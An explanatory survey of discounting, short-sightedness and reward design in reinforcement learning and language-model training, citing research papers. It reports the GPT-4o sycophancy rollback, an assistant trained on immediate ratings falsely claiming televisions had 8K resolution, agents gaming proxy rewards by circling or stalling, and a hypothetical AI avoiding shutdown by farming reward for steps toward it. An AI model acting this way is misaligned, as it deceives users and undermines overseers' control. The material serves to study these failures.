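$$\text{loss} \;\le\; \frac{\gamma_e-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_e)(1-\gamma)}R_{\max} \;+\; \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,|\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}$$

Here $\gamma_e$ is the evaluation discount factor, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, and n is the number of times the data cover each action in each state. |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and $|\Pi_\gamma|$ is the number of policies that can be optimal at γ. The first term is the loss from planning over a shorter horizon than the owner's, and it falls to zero as γ approaches $\gamma_e$. The second term is the loss from planning with a wrong model, which grows with γ and shrinks as data accumulate.

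The formula explains the shape of the results but is too loose for choosing γ. With $\gamma_e$ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, its term for the loss from looking less far ahead is already 90 times the largest reward, while the worst possible loss is 100 times the largest reward.

The random environments also favoured short horizons. Each action could lead to five of the ten states, so the effects of a choice probably faded within a few steps. A shop where a new branch takes two years to pay for itself would be a harder test of a short horizon. Even when the model is accurate, the loss from a short horizon depends on the task. Jiang, Singh and Tewari identify features of the rewards and transitions that limit this loss in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*.

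The problem remains even with a perfect model if the agent can only sample from it. The 2015 team also tested UCT, an algorithm that plans by simulating possible futures from the current state, on a benchmark task with episodes of hundreds of steps. An intermediate planning depth earned the most reward whether UCT ran 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulations per decision, and the best depth increased with the number of simulations.

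The best horizon may also vary within a task. For example, an agent running a shop may predict ordinary weekdays well and holidays badly. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) presents an agent that learns how much error its model accumulates around each state and plans fewer steps ahead where that error is large. The agent learned good policies more efficiently than the paper's baseline agents.

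### A low discount factor as a penalty

Agents without a world model can also benefit from a lower γ. Many of them use *temporal-difference learning*, in which the agent keeps an estimate V(s) of each state's value. After moving from state s to s′ with reward r, it shifts V(s) towards r + γV(s′). Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, show what happens when the agent uses a γ below the true factor $\gamma_e$. The size of its correction can be rewritten as

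$$r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)=\frac{\gamma}{\gamma_e}\left[\frac{\gamma_e}{\gamma}\,r+\gamma_e V(s')-V(s)-\frac{\gamma_e-\gamma}{\gamma}\,V(s)\right]$$

The expression in brackets is the correction that an agent with the true discount factor would make, with rewards scaled up slightly, plus a final term that pulls V(s) towards zero. That term has the same effect as a penalty of λV(s)², where λ = (γ_e − γ)/(2γ). If the true factor is 0.99, training at 0.9 gives λ = 0.05, and training at 0.5 gives λ = 0.49. Such a penalty, which statisticians call *regularisation*, holds down large estimates that rest on a few lucky observations.

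Amit and colleagues tested this on small random grids, where a lower γ gave more accurate value estimates when data were scarce. They then trained simulated robots on up to 200,000 steps of experience and scored them on undiscounted reward. A γ of around 0.99 worked best with all 200,000 steps. With fewer steps, a lower γ generally did better, such as 0.8 for a four-legged robot.

A lower γ helped less when the data covered some states much more than others. Lowering γ penalizes a state's value estimate each time the agent updates it, so the penalty has little effect on rarely visited states, where the estimates are least reliable.

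An engineer can also penalise large parameters instead of shortening the horizon. On the small grids, doing this with γ at 0.99 worked about as well as lowering γ. On the robots, neither method was consistently better. The advantage of a low γ in these experiments is therefore not evidence that ignoring distant rewards is useful in itself.

A high γ also adds noise, because it makes the agent learn from a sum of many more random rewards. If each reward varies independently with standard deviation σ, the discounted return has a standard deviation of

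$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}}$$

If a shop's daily takings vary independently with a standard deviation of 20 coins, the standard deviation of the discounted return is 46 coins at γ = 0.9, 142 at γ = 0.99 and 447 at γ = 0.999. A window display that brings in 10 extra coins tomorrow adds the same amount to the return at every γ, but detecting that effect in the return takes almost 100 times as many trials at 0.999 as at 0.9.

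How much this noise matters depends on the learning algorithm. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, trained agents to adjust a setting of a genetic algorithm, a search method that mutates and recombines candidate solutions. Some episodes were much longer than others, and a conventional discount factor consistently made performance worse. Removing discounting (γ = 1) solved this for DDQN, which learns the value of each action. PPO, which adjusts the policy directly, had high variance without discounting.

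### Reasoning models trained with a discount

Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. Each *token* they write, which is a word or piece of a word, takes time and computing power. With γ at its usual value of 1, a correct answer earns the same reward however long the reasoning is. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) lowered γ slightly to shorten the reasoning.

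They treat each token as a step. The model receives a reward of 1 at the end if its answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Suppose it succeeds with probability p, and its successful attempts take L tokens on average. With ε = 1 − γ, the expected discounted reward is approximately

$$J_\gamma \approx p\,\bigl[1-\varepsilon\,(L-1)\bigr]$$

When ε is small enough, any difference in p outweighs any difference in length. If two policies have the same p, the one with the smaller L scores higher. A Blackwell-optimal policy in this setting therefore has the highest possible accuracy and, among policies with that accuracy, the shortest successful answers. The approximation leaves out terms of order ε², which can be large unless ε is small compared with 1/H, where H is the maximum length.

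Suppose one policy answers correctly 90% of the time using 100 tokens, and another answers correctly 95% of the time using 1,000. The longer policy earns more discounted reward if 0.95γ¹⁰⁰⁰ > 0.90γ¹⁰⁰, which requires γ above about 0.99994.

| γ | 90% in 100 tokens | 95% in 1,000 tokens | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.814 | 0.349 | short |
| 0.9999 | 0.891 | 0.860 | short |
| 0.99999 | 0.899 | 0.941 | long |
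| 1 | 0.900 | 0.950 | long |

At γ = 0.9999, the effective horizon is 10,000 tokens, ten times the length of the longer answer, but the shorter answer still earns more discounted reward. The extra 900 tokens reduce the reward by 8.6%, while the better accuracy raises it by only 5.6%. Discounting can therefore change which answer is preferred even when the horizon is much longer than the episode. If the 95% policy needed 10,000 tokens, γ would have to exceed about 0.9999945 for that policy to earn more.

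Ayoub and colleagues prove that for a finite set of policies, there is always a threshold for γ below 1. They also calculate how close to 1 it could be, but their formula depends on the number of states. In a language model, every possible sequence of tokens is a state, so the guarantee is far too conservative to use. They suggest instead lowering γ until training accuracy begins to dip.

They discount only the reward for correctness, and count only the tokens between tags that mark the reasoning. If K is the number of those tokens, the total reward is

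$$R = \gamma^{K} r_{\text{correct}} + r_{\text{format}}$$

Discounting the whole response reduced accuracy by 0.5 to 1 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The models sometimes left out required tags or dropped zeros from long numbers. Discounting can also make a model stop early and lose its ability to reason, so the team penalised large departures from a recent copy of the model and updated that copy during training. Because shorter answers provide less training text, the team also gave the discounted models more attempts where needed.

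The main results include MATH, a harder set of problems, and four competition or university-level sets for Phi-4, a larger model from Microsoft:

| Model and test | Accuracy, undiscounted | Accuracy, discounted | Tokens, undiscounted | Tokens, discounted | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 | −22% |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 | −13% |
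| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 | −22% |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 | −21% |
| Phi-4, AMC 2023 | 51.0% | 61.0% | 1,134 | 716 | −37% |
| Phi-4, AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,264 | 800 | −37% |
| Phi-4, Minerva | 28.5% | 29.9% | 554 | 318 | −43% |
| Phi-4, Olympiad | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 | −33% |

Answers are consistently shorter with discounting, and accuracy on GSM8K and MATH is practically unchanged. This is partly because, for each model, the team reported the discounted version with the shortest answers among those that at least matched the undiscounted model's accuracy in training. The accuracy figures in the table are still informative because they come from separate test problems.

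Phi-4's gains on AMC and AIME are less certain. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the improvement is fewer than two more correct answers per attempt. The theory doesn't predict higher accuracy, and Ayoub and colleagues leave open whether shorter reasoning generalises better.

In tests of a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, on GSM8K, lowering γ kept shortening the answers but eventually reduced accuracy too, as in the worked example.

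The discount serves a different purpose in this work than it did for Jiang and Amit's agents, which did better on an unchanged long-run measure when given a shorter horizon. For a reasoning model, γ mainly penalizes the use of tokens, and Ayoub and colleagues note that a small fixed penalty per token has the same effect. An owner who pays for computing time may want that penalty in the objective. If she cares only about correct answers, any γ low enough to trade accuracy for brevity makes the model myopic by her standard.

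### Agents that set their own discount factor

The best training horizon depends on the data, so an engineer can try to use the data to choose it. Jiang and colleagues split each data set into three parts, planned with two of them at various values of γ, and scored the plans on the third at the true discount factor. They repeated this with each part held out and chose the γ with the best average score. This method performed nearly as well as the best fixed γ at every data size. They warn that a small test portion can make a myopic policy look better than it is.

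*Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, van Hasselt and Silver, 2018) made this kind of check part of training. The agent first updates its policy using its current γ, then evaluates the updated policy on fresh experience with a separate, fixed discount factor γ′. Because the update is a smooth function of γ, the agent can calculate a *meta-gradient*, which shows whether a slightly higher or lower γ would have given a better result, and adjust γ accordingly.

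In a toy chain of ten steps, half the steps gave a small steady reward and the other half gave pure noise. An agent that could learn a separate γ for each state learned a high γ where the reward was steady and a low γ where it was noise. On 57 Atari games, an agent that adjusted one overall γ, along with one other setting, achieved the best performance published at the time.

Two later systems, both from 2020, let the agent adjust more. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* used a neural network to learn the entire target for the agent's updates, whereas Xu and colleagues had adjusted only settings such as γ. DeepMind's Agent57 trained a family of policies with different discount factors and degrees of exploration, and learned during play which to use. It was the first agent to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 Atari games.

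Even when an algorithm adjusts γ automatically, the designer still has to choose a horizon by setting γ′. Automatic adjustment can also make the agent more short-sighted. Bonnet, Midgley and Laterre (2022), in *Debiasing Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning by Learning the Outer Value Function*, found that existing methods used the wrong value estimates when they checked an update. The check should discount later rewards by γ′, but it used state values the agent had learned with its own γ, which is usually lower. The check therefore undervalued later rewards, made myopic policies look better than they were, and pushed γ down further.

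They demonstrated this in a toy task that required a long horizon. Agents that started with γ = 0.95 never raised it and settled on the myopic policy. Agents with a second set of value estimates, learned with γ′, raised γ and solved the task. In the video game Snake, starting from γ = 0.8, agents with the correction raised γ faster and learned sooner than agents without it, though both eventually reached the maximum score.

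## How does reward design make an agent short-sighted, and how can it prevent that?

A discount factor multiplies rewards, so it has no effect on a consequence that no reward reflects. Suppose the shop's owner adds a chat assistant that helps customers choose a television. Each customer rates the chat as soon as it ends, and that rating is the assistant's only reward. A week later, some customers find that their television lacks a feature the assistant promised, and they bring it back. If the whole chat counts as one step, the return is

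$$G = r_0$$

and γ has nothing to multiply. Training with γ at 0, 0.99 or 1 produces the same assistant, however much the owner loses on refunds. To change this, she has to change what the reward measures or when she collects it.

The rating does depend on the future in one way, because a customer will usually rate the chat partly by how well he expects the television to suit him. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLHS* that the assistant influences this expectation. It can earn a high rating by giving good advice or by making a poor choice sound good. Training on immediate ratings can therefore teach the assistant to cause refunds, which is worse than ignoring them.

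### Approval of a single reply

Many language-model assistants learn partly through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Raters compare replies to a prompt, and training makes replies like the preferred ones more likely. In *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) agree that this works well when a rater can judge success at once, for example by checking whether code runs. It works less well for advice on a relationship or a hard decision, where the reply that pleases now is often not the one that helps later.

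Adding up the ratings over a whole conversation doesn't solve the problem. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants to write an engaging article. A model may earn high ratings for drafting a good introduction and then a good list of conclusions, even if the two don't fit together. Asking whether the ending should match the tone of the introduction would help the article more, though it adds no text.

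In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, then withdrew it because it had made the model *sycophantic*. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that month, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how users' interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

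OpenAI published a longer account in May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains its models on many reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift.

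OpenAI's offline tests and a trial with a small number of users both looked good. Such user trials track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they mostly measure the same immediate approval that the new signal rewarded. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release.

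OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the model's previous version the next day. It said it would revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", but didn't explain in either account how it would measure that. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when user trials look good. Because the update changed several things at once, we can't tell from this episode how much of the sycophancy came from the new signal.

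### Rating a reply after its consequences

Liang and colleagues tested the timing of feedback in a simulated marketplace. An assistant could see the features and prices of three products. A simulated customer had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and had to ask the assistant about the products before deciding which to buy, if any. A larger language model made the customer's decisions, simulated the outcomes and gave the ratings.

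The researchers scored the result for the customer at 0 if he bought nothing and −1 if his purchase didn't meet the requirement. If it did, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price he paid. For example, a customer who paid $1,800 when the cheapest suitable television cost $1,000 scored 0.56.

One version of the assistant learned from ratings given right after the chat, and the other from *hindsight* ratings, which the simulated customer gave after finding out whether the purchase met the requirement. Training Llama 2 7B, a small Meta model, on immediate ratings produced an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average score of −0.71, far worse than buying nothing. Compared with immediate ratings, hindsight ratings lowered satisfaction to 0.41 but raised the score to 0.18. In one example, a model trained on immediate ratings falsely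 told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution.

The team then had 200 people shop with assistants based on a newer model, Llama 3 8B:

| | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

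People liked the two assistants about equally at the end of the chat, so a trial based on immediate approval could not have shown which one served them better.

Hindsight ratings leave γ and the episode length unchanged. They work because the rater no longer has to predict the outcome. Liang and colleagues keep the chat out of the simulator's prompt, so the assistant can't improve the simulated outcome by misdescribing a product. It could still learn to recommend products that the simulator overrates. But the simulator doesn't have to be very good. When the team used the assistant's own small model to simulate outcomes, the average score was 0.12, compared with 0.18 with the larger model.

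Liang and colleagues also prove a limit on what raters miss when they see only the first N steps of consequences. If rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, the difference that raters see between two policies is within

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

of the true difference. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, that is 9 at N = 0, about 3.1 at N = 10 and about 0.05 at N = 50. The result assumes that raters judge what they have seen without bias. In the marketplace, one simulated discovery was enough, because each customer had a single requirement that the product either met or did not. The researchers accept that decisions with many stages would need more elaborate simulations.

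### Rewarding a reply for the rest of the conversation

A clarifying question is a small investment. It delays the answer by a turn in order to make the answer better. Wu and colleagues reward each reply for its expected effect on the whole conversation:

$$\text{reward}(m_j)=\mathbb{E}\left[R^*(\text{conversation so far},\ m_j,\ \text{later turns})\right]$$

Here $m_j$ is the model's reply at turn j, and $R^*$ scores a complete conversation. The score is a measure of task success, such as whether the final code works, plus a rating of how engaging the conversation was, minus a penalty for length. A second language model plays a user with a hidden goal and continues the conversation for a few turns, which gives an estimate of the expected value.

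In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply supplies code immediately but guesses wrongly what the user wants. The other asks about the user's preferences. A judge that scores only the helpfulness of the current reply rates the first higher. A check for correct code gives both replies zero, since the first reply's code is wrong and the second has none. A reward that covers the next two or three turns is much higher for the question, because it leads to correct code within those turns.

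On a document-writing task, rewards based on looking one to three turns ahead worked better than rewards based only on the current reply, even with the same components. Looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between performance and the amount of computation.

Wu and colleagues compared their trained model with the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B, prompted to ask questions. Training raised accuracy on hard maths problems from 12.5% to 16.5% and the pass rate on coding problems from 11% to 13%. Interactivity ratings rose more, from 62 to 92 out of 100 on the document task, but a language model gave those ratings, and the training reward had included a similar rating. Better evidence comes from a study with 201 people, in which Wu and colleagues report that training raised user satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%.

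Training with a reward designed to prevent short-sighted answers also made the model ask for clarification when it didn't need to. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% for the base model, but it answered only 72% of the clear ones directly, down from 90%.

### Outcomes that arrive weeks later

A conversation can go well and still leave the user worse off a month later. Anderson and colleagues describe a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. Each comforting answer may be reasonable, but weeks of them can delay an honest look at the situation. The researchers argue that AI companies should offer at least one opt-in mode trained and evaluated for long-term well-being. Companies could measure this by asking users days or weeks later about outcomes such as regret and progress towards their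 goals.

Measuring a result late makes it hard to work out which earlier actions caused it, a problem called *credit assignment*. Over a month, a user may receive hundreds of replies, while work, sleep and friends also affect how he feels. If one reply raised his well-being score a month later by 0.01 standard deviations, an experiment would need about 157,000 users in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. If the same reply raised its immediate rating by half a standard deviation, 63 users in each group would be enough. Training therefore tends to follow the immediate rating, even when everyone agrees that the later outcome matters more.

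Anderson and colleagues suggest several signals that could stand in for the late outcome. The one that needs the fewest resources is a score for each reply, based on features that psychologists link to well-being, such as inviting the user to consider another person's perspective. Researchers would still have to check that these features lead to better outcomes. With more resources, they could train a model to predict a conversation's outcome from part of it, and use the predictions to reward individual replies. Comparing whole conversations by their eventual outcomes takes still more resources. It avoids dividing the credit among replies, but the outcomes take time to collect.

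Two objections are that follow-up surveys are noisy and threaten privacy, and that an assistant trained for well-being could become paternalistic. Anderson and colleagues take both seriously, and propose that users opt in and can overrule the assistant. They add that the current alternative, training on measures such as engagement, may also affect users' lives in the long run without anyone checking how. This is a good argument for trying, but theirs is a position paper and does not test such an assistant. Rewarding real outcomes also carries risks, because a system can earn more reward by influencing the people who report those outcomes.

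### Moving future value into the present reward

Rewarding an action for improving a forecast is an established technique in reinforcement learning, where it is known as *potential-based shaping*. The designer gives each state s a *potential* Φ(s), an estimate of how promising that state is. When the agent moves from s to s′, the designer adds

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the ordinary reward. In the shop, the potential could be an estimate of the future takings that the current stock and cash will bring. An agent that restocks the shelves then earns a reward on the same day, and one that sells the stock off cheaply takes a loss immediately.

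Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that this addition never changes which policies are optimal. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, sets out their proof. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives a shorter derivation that adds up the shaped rewards over T steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[r_t+\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right]=G+\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

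The potential of each intermediate state appears twice with the same weight, positive when the agent arrives and negative when it leaves, so the two terms cancel. The starting potential Φ(s₀) doesn't depend on what the agent does. In a task that never ends, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount and doesn't affect their ranking.

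The cancellation works for any Φ, so a bad estimate doesn't change the optimal policy. According to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), this remains true if the designer revises Φ during training. The cancellation also prevents an agent from repeatedly collecting a bonus for the same useful state by going in circles. *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (2019) states that only potential-based additions guarantee an unchanged optimal policy.

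In a task that ends, the final potential must be zero for the guarantee to hold. Suppose the shop's agent trains on 30-day episodes and Φ values the stock left on day 30 at 500 coins. If the agent keeps that 500, it has a reason to finish with full shelves. If the final potential is zero, the agent loses the 500 at the last step and will sell off the stock beforehand, as it would have done without shaping. An owner who plans to stay open may prefer full shelves, but she has to change the objective to get them. Anderson and colleagues make the same distinction for language models, where shaping helps with credit assignment but someone still has to specify the long-term objective.

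### When a myopic agent acts optimally

If the designer sets Φ equal to the true value of each state, even an agent with γ = 0 makes the best long-term choice. In the earlier choice between the wholesaler and the regular customers, if the later states are worth 100 and 130 and the owner's γ is 0.9, the current state is worth 142, the value of its best action.

| Choice | Reward now | Value of next state | Long-run value | Shaped reward |
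|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell to the wholesaler | 40 | 100 | 40 + 90 = 130 | 130 − 142 = −12 |
| Sell to regular customers | 25 | 130 | 25 + 117 = 142 | 142 − 142 = 0 |

Under the shaped reward, a fully myopic agent therefore sells to the regular customers, and it makes the best choice in every other state too. An action's expected shaped reward is its long-run value minus the long-run value of the best available action, so it is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one. The agent only has to choose the action with the largest expected immediate reward, because the shaped reward already accounts for the owner's discount factor.

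A designer who knew the true values would already have solved the problem, so in practice Φ is an estimate. The harm from a bad estimate depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose the designer shapes the reward with γ, but the agent discounts at a lower factor, $\gamma_a$. The potentials then cancel only partly, and apart from a constant the agent maximises

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma_a^t\,r_t+(\gamma-\gamma_a)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma_a^t\,\Phi(s_{t+1})$$

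If $\gamma_a$ equals γ, the second sum disappears and errors in Φ don't affect the optimal policy. If $\gamma_a$ is 0, only $r_0+\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ remains, and the agent's only information about the future is the designer's Φ. In the wholesaler example, the myopic agent still chooses correctly if the designer underestimates the 30-coin difference between the two states, as long as the estimate stays above 16.7 coins. Below that, the agent sells everything to the wholesaler.

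*Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that the loss from such a scheme has two parts. One comes from imperfect learning and is easier to reduce with limited experience when the horizon is short. The other comes from relying on the designer's estimate and can be large if the estimate is bad. Jiang and colleagues found a similar trade-off, but their short-horizon agents ignored distant rewards, whereas this scheme replaces those rewards with the estimate.

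Shaping can also speed up learning for an agent that keeps its full horizon. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011) reports that, for an agent that stores its value estimates in a table, shaping has the same effect as starting those estimates at Φ. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) finds that shaping does not in itself make random exploration more efficient, and attributes shaping's practical success to these starting values.

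### How much foresight a reward function requires

Suppose a shop can take 10 coins today or accept an order that pays 100 coins in five days. An agent with discount factor γ accepts the order only if 100γ⁵ is more than 10, which requires γ above about 0.63. If the reward function instead gives 20 coins for each of five days' work, starting today, even an agent with γ = 0 accepts.

In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) measure how far-sighted an agent must be for a given reward function to lead it to a target policy chosen by the designer. They call this measure the *subjective discount*. It is the lowest discount factor at which the target policy is optimal, provided that the policy stays optimal at every factor from there up to the environment's own γ. Shaping the reward with the true values lowers the subjective discount to zero.

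Sowerby and colleagues compared reward functions on a row of 60 states where the agent starts at one end and should walk to the other. The environment's own discount factor, γ, was 0.95. They required the correct action to be worth at least 0.01 more than the alternative, because a learner can easily miss a smaller difference.

| Reward function | Subjective discount | Effective horizon |
|---|---|---|
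| +1 at the goal, 0 elsewhere | none (difference too small) | – |
| −1 for each step | 0.925 | 13 steps |
| −1 for each step, +1 at the goal | 0.924 | 13 steps |
| The same, with 19 equally rewarded subgoals | 0.951 | 20 steps |
| The same, with subgoal rewards that rise towards the goal | 0.823 | 6 steps |
| A separately chosen reward for every state | 0.213 | 1.3 steps |

The agents learned much faster with rising subgoal rewards than with equal ones. Equal subgoal rewards were worse than having no subgoal rewards, so more frequent reward doesn't automatically reduce the need for foresight. A different reward function that assigned a value to every state performed much worse than the one in the table because it left almost no difference between the right action and the wrong one.

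In a small grid with a goal and a lava pit, agents learned fastest at an intermediate subjective discount, so the lowest value wasn't always best. Sowerby and colleagues suspect the cause is the same regularising effect that Jiang and colleagues found with lower discount factors.

These were small environments with simple learners, and choosing the rewards required knowing both the target policy and how the environment responds to each action. A designer who already knows the right long-term behaviour can therefore often write a reward that leads a short-sighted agent to follow it. For the television assistant or the user seeking reassurance, the designer first has to find out which replies lead to good outcomes.

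## How does reward design make an agent hoard, stall or decline to act?

To make the agent more far-sighted, a shop owner might give it a small reward for every day the warehouse is full, since a full warehouse lets the shop make a large sale later. The agent may respond by keeping the warehouse full and never selling anything.

A *terminal goal* is what someone wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is what they want only because it leads to something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream while an AI assistant observes her. If she likes the taste, the assistant should cook vegetables more often. If she eats them only for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream.

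### A small bonus for a means to an end

Marklund and colleagues use an environment with three states to show how much harm such a mix-up can do. The second column describes the environment in shop terms.

| State | In the shop | True reward per step | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | rebuilding the stock | 0 | if the agent tries to move on, it succeeds with a small probability ε |
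| Instrumental | full warehouse, with storage to pay for | −1 | the agent stays, or moves on to the goal |
| Goal | selling the whole stock | M, a large number | the agent returns to the common state |

The designer wants the highest average reward per step, which the agent gets by always moving on. Suppose M is 100 and ε is 1/98. The agent then spends an average of 98 steps per cycle in the common state and one in each of the other two, so a cycle takes 100 steps on average. It earns 100 − 1 = 99 per cycle, or 0.99 per step.

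Now suppose the *proxy reward*, the reward used in training in place of the true one, is 5 in the instrumental state instead of −1.

| Policy | Proxy reward per step | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Keep cycling through the goal | (5 + 100)/100 = 1.05 | 0.99 |
| Stay in the instrumental state | 5 | −1 |
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |

An agent trained on the proxy reward goes to the instrumental state and stays there, which is the worst possible policy under the true reward. The proxy reward for that state is only a twentieth of the reward for the goal, but the agent can collect it at every step, while it can reach the goal only once in 100 steps. Any proxy reward above 100/99, or about 1.01, for the instrumental state is enough to keep the agent there.

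Average reward gives the distant future full weight, so short-sightedness isn't the cause. A sufficiently myopic agent would stay in the instrumental state only if the proxy reward there were much higher. With γ = 0, for example, an agent rewarded for the state it enters would move on to collect the reward of 100.

Marklund and colleagues say that a proxy reward $\hat r$ *conflates* reward and value if, for some β above 0 and up to 1,

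$$c\,\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$$

Here r is the true reward and $V_*$ is the *relative value* of a state, the total future reward under the best policy in excess of the long-run average. The constants k and c (which must be positive) only shift and rescale the proxy, so they don't affect which policy is best. β is the degree of conflation.

In the worked example, the instrumental state's relative value is about 97 higher than the common state's, because the agent has finished a 98-step wait, with each step worth 0.99. Mixing in 6% of the relative values (β = 0.06) raises the instrumental state's reward from −1 to about 5, but a β just above 0.02 is enough to trap the agent.

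They prove that for any minimum degree of conflation, however slight, the best policy under the proxy earns a true reward of −1 per step if M is large enough and ε small enough. A larger M makes the problem worse because it also makes the instrumental state more valuable. With ε at 1/98 and β at 0.1, each extra coin at the goal adds nearly 0.1 to the proxy reward for staying put, but only about 0.01 per step to the proxy reward for cycling.

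Potential-based shaping avoids this problem, as does a reward exactly equal to each action's long-run advantage over the alternatives. But Marklund and colleagues cite experiments by Knox and others in which agents did poorly when the learned reward only approximated that advantage.

The theorem covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect the problem wherever an agent can rarely reach high-reward states but can easily stay in a state with high value and low reward. They accept that a real proxy is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

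### How learned rewards come to pay for means

Designers can make an agent stall by rewarding it for steps toward a goal. In a boat-racing game that Amodei and Clark described in 2016, the agent earned reward for hitting targets along the course. It drove in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the lap. In a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, an agent on a simulated bicycle earned reward for getting closer to its destination and learned to ride in circles.

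Designers can also learn a reward function from people's choices between short clips of behaviour. A common method assumes that people prefer the clip that contains more total reward. But people also care about where the clip leaves the agent. Someone watching a robot look for treasure will prefer a clip in which it moves towards the treasure, even if it doesn't arrive. The method then attributes reward to the movement itself.

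Marklund and colleagues prove that this can lead to complete conflation of reward and value. Suppose people compare single steps from the same starting state and judge each step by its reward plus the value of the next state. With unlimited data that link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, so β is 1. In the three-state example with ε = 1/98, an agent trained on that reward gets stuck whenever the goal is worth more than about 1.01. Longer clips produce a learned reward that mixes reward and value.

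Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards in 2018, and Marklund and colleagues cite two of their results. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to get past a ladder to collect a key. The learned reward function rewarded reaching the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. In *Private Eye*, the agent moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, and kept collecting the learned reward without scoring in the game.

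Marklund and colleagues also describe a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists often ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then gradually extend the time. A system that earns reward whenever a patient resists briefly could repeat that exercise forever, because the reward stops when a cured patient leaves. They suggest that even an AI system whose designer wants it to shut down could avoid doing so by repeatedly collecting reward for steps towards shutdown.

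Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, explains a repair that he and Marklund proposed in 2024. It scores each clip by the rewards inside it plus the value of its last state:

$$\text{score}=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_T)$$

The method learns both r and V from people's choices, so V rather than r can account for a preference for ending near the treasure. The clips still need to be varied. If every comparison is between single steps from the same state, and reward depends only on the state, the starting reward cancels out and the choices contain information only about V. Marklund and colleagues also warn that separating r from V perfectly may be too difficult, and even slight conflation can trap an agent.

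### Penalties that make inaction the best policy

An agent may also do nothing because acting risks a penalty. Suppose a self-driving car earns 1 for each completed trip and −100 for each crash, and crashes on 2% of its trips. The expected reward for a trip is

$$0.98\times 1-0.02\times 100=-1.02$$

Staying parked earns 0, so it is the better choice. The car breaks even at a crash risk of 1/101, or just under 1%.

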